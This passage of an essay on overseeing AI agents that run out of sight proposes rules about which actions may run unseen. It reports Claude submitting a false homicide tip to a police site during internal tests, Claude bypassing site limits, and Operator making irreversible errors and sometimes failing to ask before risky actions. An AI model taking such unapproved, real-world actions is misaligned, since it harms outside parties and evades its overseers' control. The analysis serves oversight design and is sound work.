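| What pauses the agent | The user's absence | Someone's presence at the machine |
| What the display shows | The agent's work | A cover |
| Main danger it addresses | The agent's mistakes | Other people getting into the unlocked Mac |

Watch mode kept the agent from acting on a sensitive site while the user was away, so time spent elsewhere added nothing to the damage in the formula. It could not ensure that the user was paying attention, because a person can remain active on a page while thinking about something else. It would also have made delegating the invoice job pointless. The invoices arrive by email, so the agent would have stopped every time the writer went back to the report.

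OpenAI's documentation for Codex, one of its current agents, tells users to "stay present" for account, security, privacy, network, payment and credential settings, and to avoid tasks involving secrets unless they can approve each step. But this is only advice, so it depends on users having the self-control to follow it.

Locked use protects the owner's data well, and it improves on an earlier practice. People who wanted to control Codex remotely used to have to leave the Mac unlocked, according to heise's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state*. But locked use does not help the owner notice a wrong amount. The owner sees only what appears on the phone, so the phone has to show what a visible window might have shown. A message that reads "Task in progress" would leave p near zero, while one that showed each doubtful invoice beside its entry could let the owner check almost as well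 as someone at the desk.

### What a bystander can know

MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) describes a picture published by OpenAI in which a locked Mac's display reads "Codex is Using Your Mac", with a prompt to press any key or click to unlock. A colleague walking past could tell that an agent is active and which product it is, but not what it is doing, who asked for it, how long it has been running or whether something has gone wrong. If the display is switched off, the colleague can't tell that an agent is active at all.

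The colleague still has some power over the agent, because touching a key locks the Mac again and interrupts the work. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, this is not oversight, because the colleague doesn't know what effect the interruption will have. They might stop a harmful payment by luck, or stop a good one by touching the keyboard accidentally.

The cover is there to keep the owner's mail and accounts private, but a notice can give bystanders more information without revealing them. A better notice might read "Codex is working for Dana Reed, started 14:05. Press any key to stop it." A colleague would then know whom to call and what pressing a key will do. If someone at the machine stops the task, the owner's phone should show that, along with how far the agent had got.

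An agent can also affect people who cannot see the screen. A supplier who receives a payment reminder from an agent may not know that software wrote it, and sees no overlay, count or step list whether the agent ran in the foreground or the background.

### A false tip to the police

A 2026 case shows how long such a recipient can remain unaware. On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing.

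The police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip, so Anthropic took at most 81 days to notice it. The police then found the tip in the site's records. The harm was small because the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic's oversight played no part in limiting the harm.

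Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of incident, one of which is Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have. It says that all the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. Claude submitted the forms during the company's own work with the model, with no customer at a desktop and the agent behind another window, so the case isn't evidence of how well people supervise background agents at home or at work.

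It is still a useful example of late detection. The police site had a record of the tip from the day Claude sent it, but a record does not help people find a problem in time if they have no reason to look at it. An automated check for unexpected internet access would have missed the tip too, because the task required Claude to use live web pages. A rule that no test could submit a form to a real organisation, enforced by the software that delivers the clicks, would have helped.

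Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic went further and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This is reasonable for a test, which can use copies of websites, but an agent that has to read today's invoices needs the real mail account.

### Which tasks may run unseen

The delay and the deadline for undoing a mistake suggest a rule. An agent may work out of sight if somebody is very likely to find a mistake, and have time to correct it, before it causes harm that they can't undo. A designer can apply it in four steps:

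1. Make sure that the user can always find out whether the agent is running, and that a separate program reports when it stops or crashes.
2. Find out how likely each check is to catch a mistake, by planting errors.
3. Work out how long it takes to find nearly all the mistakes, and how long it then takes to correct them.
4. Compare the sum with the time left before the action becomes irreversible. If it is longer, hold the action as a draft or give it to a person.

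If each comparison in the invoice job catches 90% of field mix-ups, comparing every ten minutes would find 99% of them within 20 minutes. By then, the agent could have made 40 wrong entries, which would take 40 minutes to correct. The accounts have to be right by five o'clock, so the agent shouldn't save entries unseen after four.

| Action | May the agent do it unseen? |
|---|---|
| Read invoices in the mail program | Yes |
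| Save entries before 16:00 | Yes, with the comparisons running |
| Save entries after 16:00 | Only as drafts |
| Write to a supplier | Only as a draft |
| Pay suppliers | No |

The rule depends on knowing in advance which actions people can undo, which is difficult. When OpenAI ran Operator's model without safeguards on 100 typical tasks, it made 13 mistakes. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person, which is obviously hard to undo, but also less obvious cases. The agent set a medication reminder for the wrong date, which is easy to correct only if someone notices before a dose is missed, and it twice removed labels from many emails at once. That model is nearly two years old and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but classifying actions is still difficult. The safest response is to treat unfamiliar actions as irreversible, which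 would keep many harmless tasks waiting for a person.

The model shouldn't decide by itself which actions are risky. OpenAI trained Operator to ask before risky actions, and it did so in 92% of the cases that called for it. The remaining 8% matter more when nobody is watching. Software that intercepts emails and payments would catch those cases too, as long as it covered every way the agent could send them.

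A more basic objection is that the rule leaves the most dangerous actions to people, who often approve things without checking them. The answer is to delay these actions or make them reversible where possible. An outbox that holds each email for an hour, or a payment run that the company can cancel until the evening, gives the comparisons time to work. If an action can't be delayed or reversed, the agent should only prepare the payment or form, and the person should submit it themselves.

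The rule also applies to each task separately. If ten agents work unseen and each would leave an average of 12 wrong entries before its software paused it, one fault in a shared model could produce 120. The company should therefore apply the limit to the combined total for all tasks that could fail together.

Finally, every job could pass the test while the user became worse at overseeing them. After a year of invoices that matched, the writer might no longer know what a normal one looked like, and the estimate of how likely they were to notice a mistake would be out of date. Entering a few invoices by hand each week might preserve that knowledge, and repeating the test with planted errors would show whether it had.
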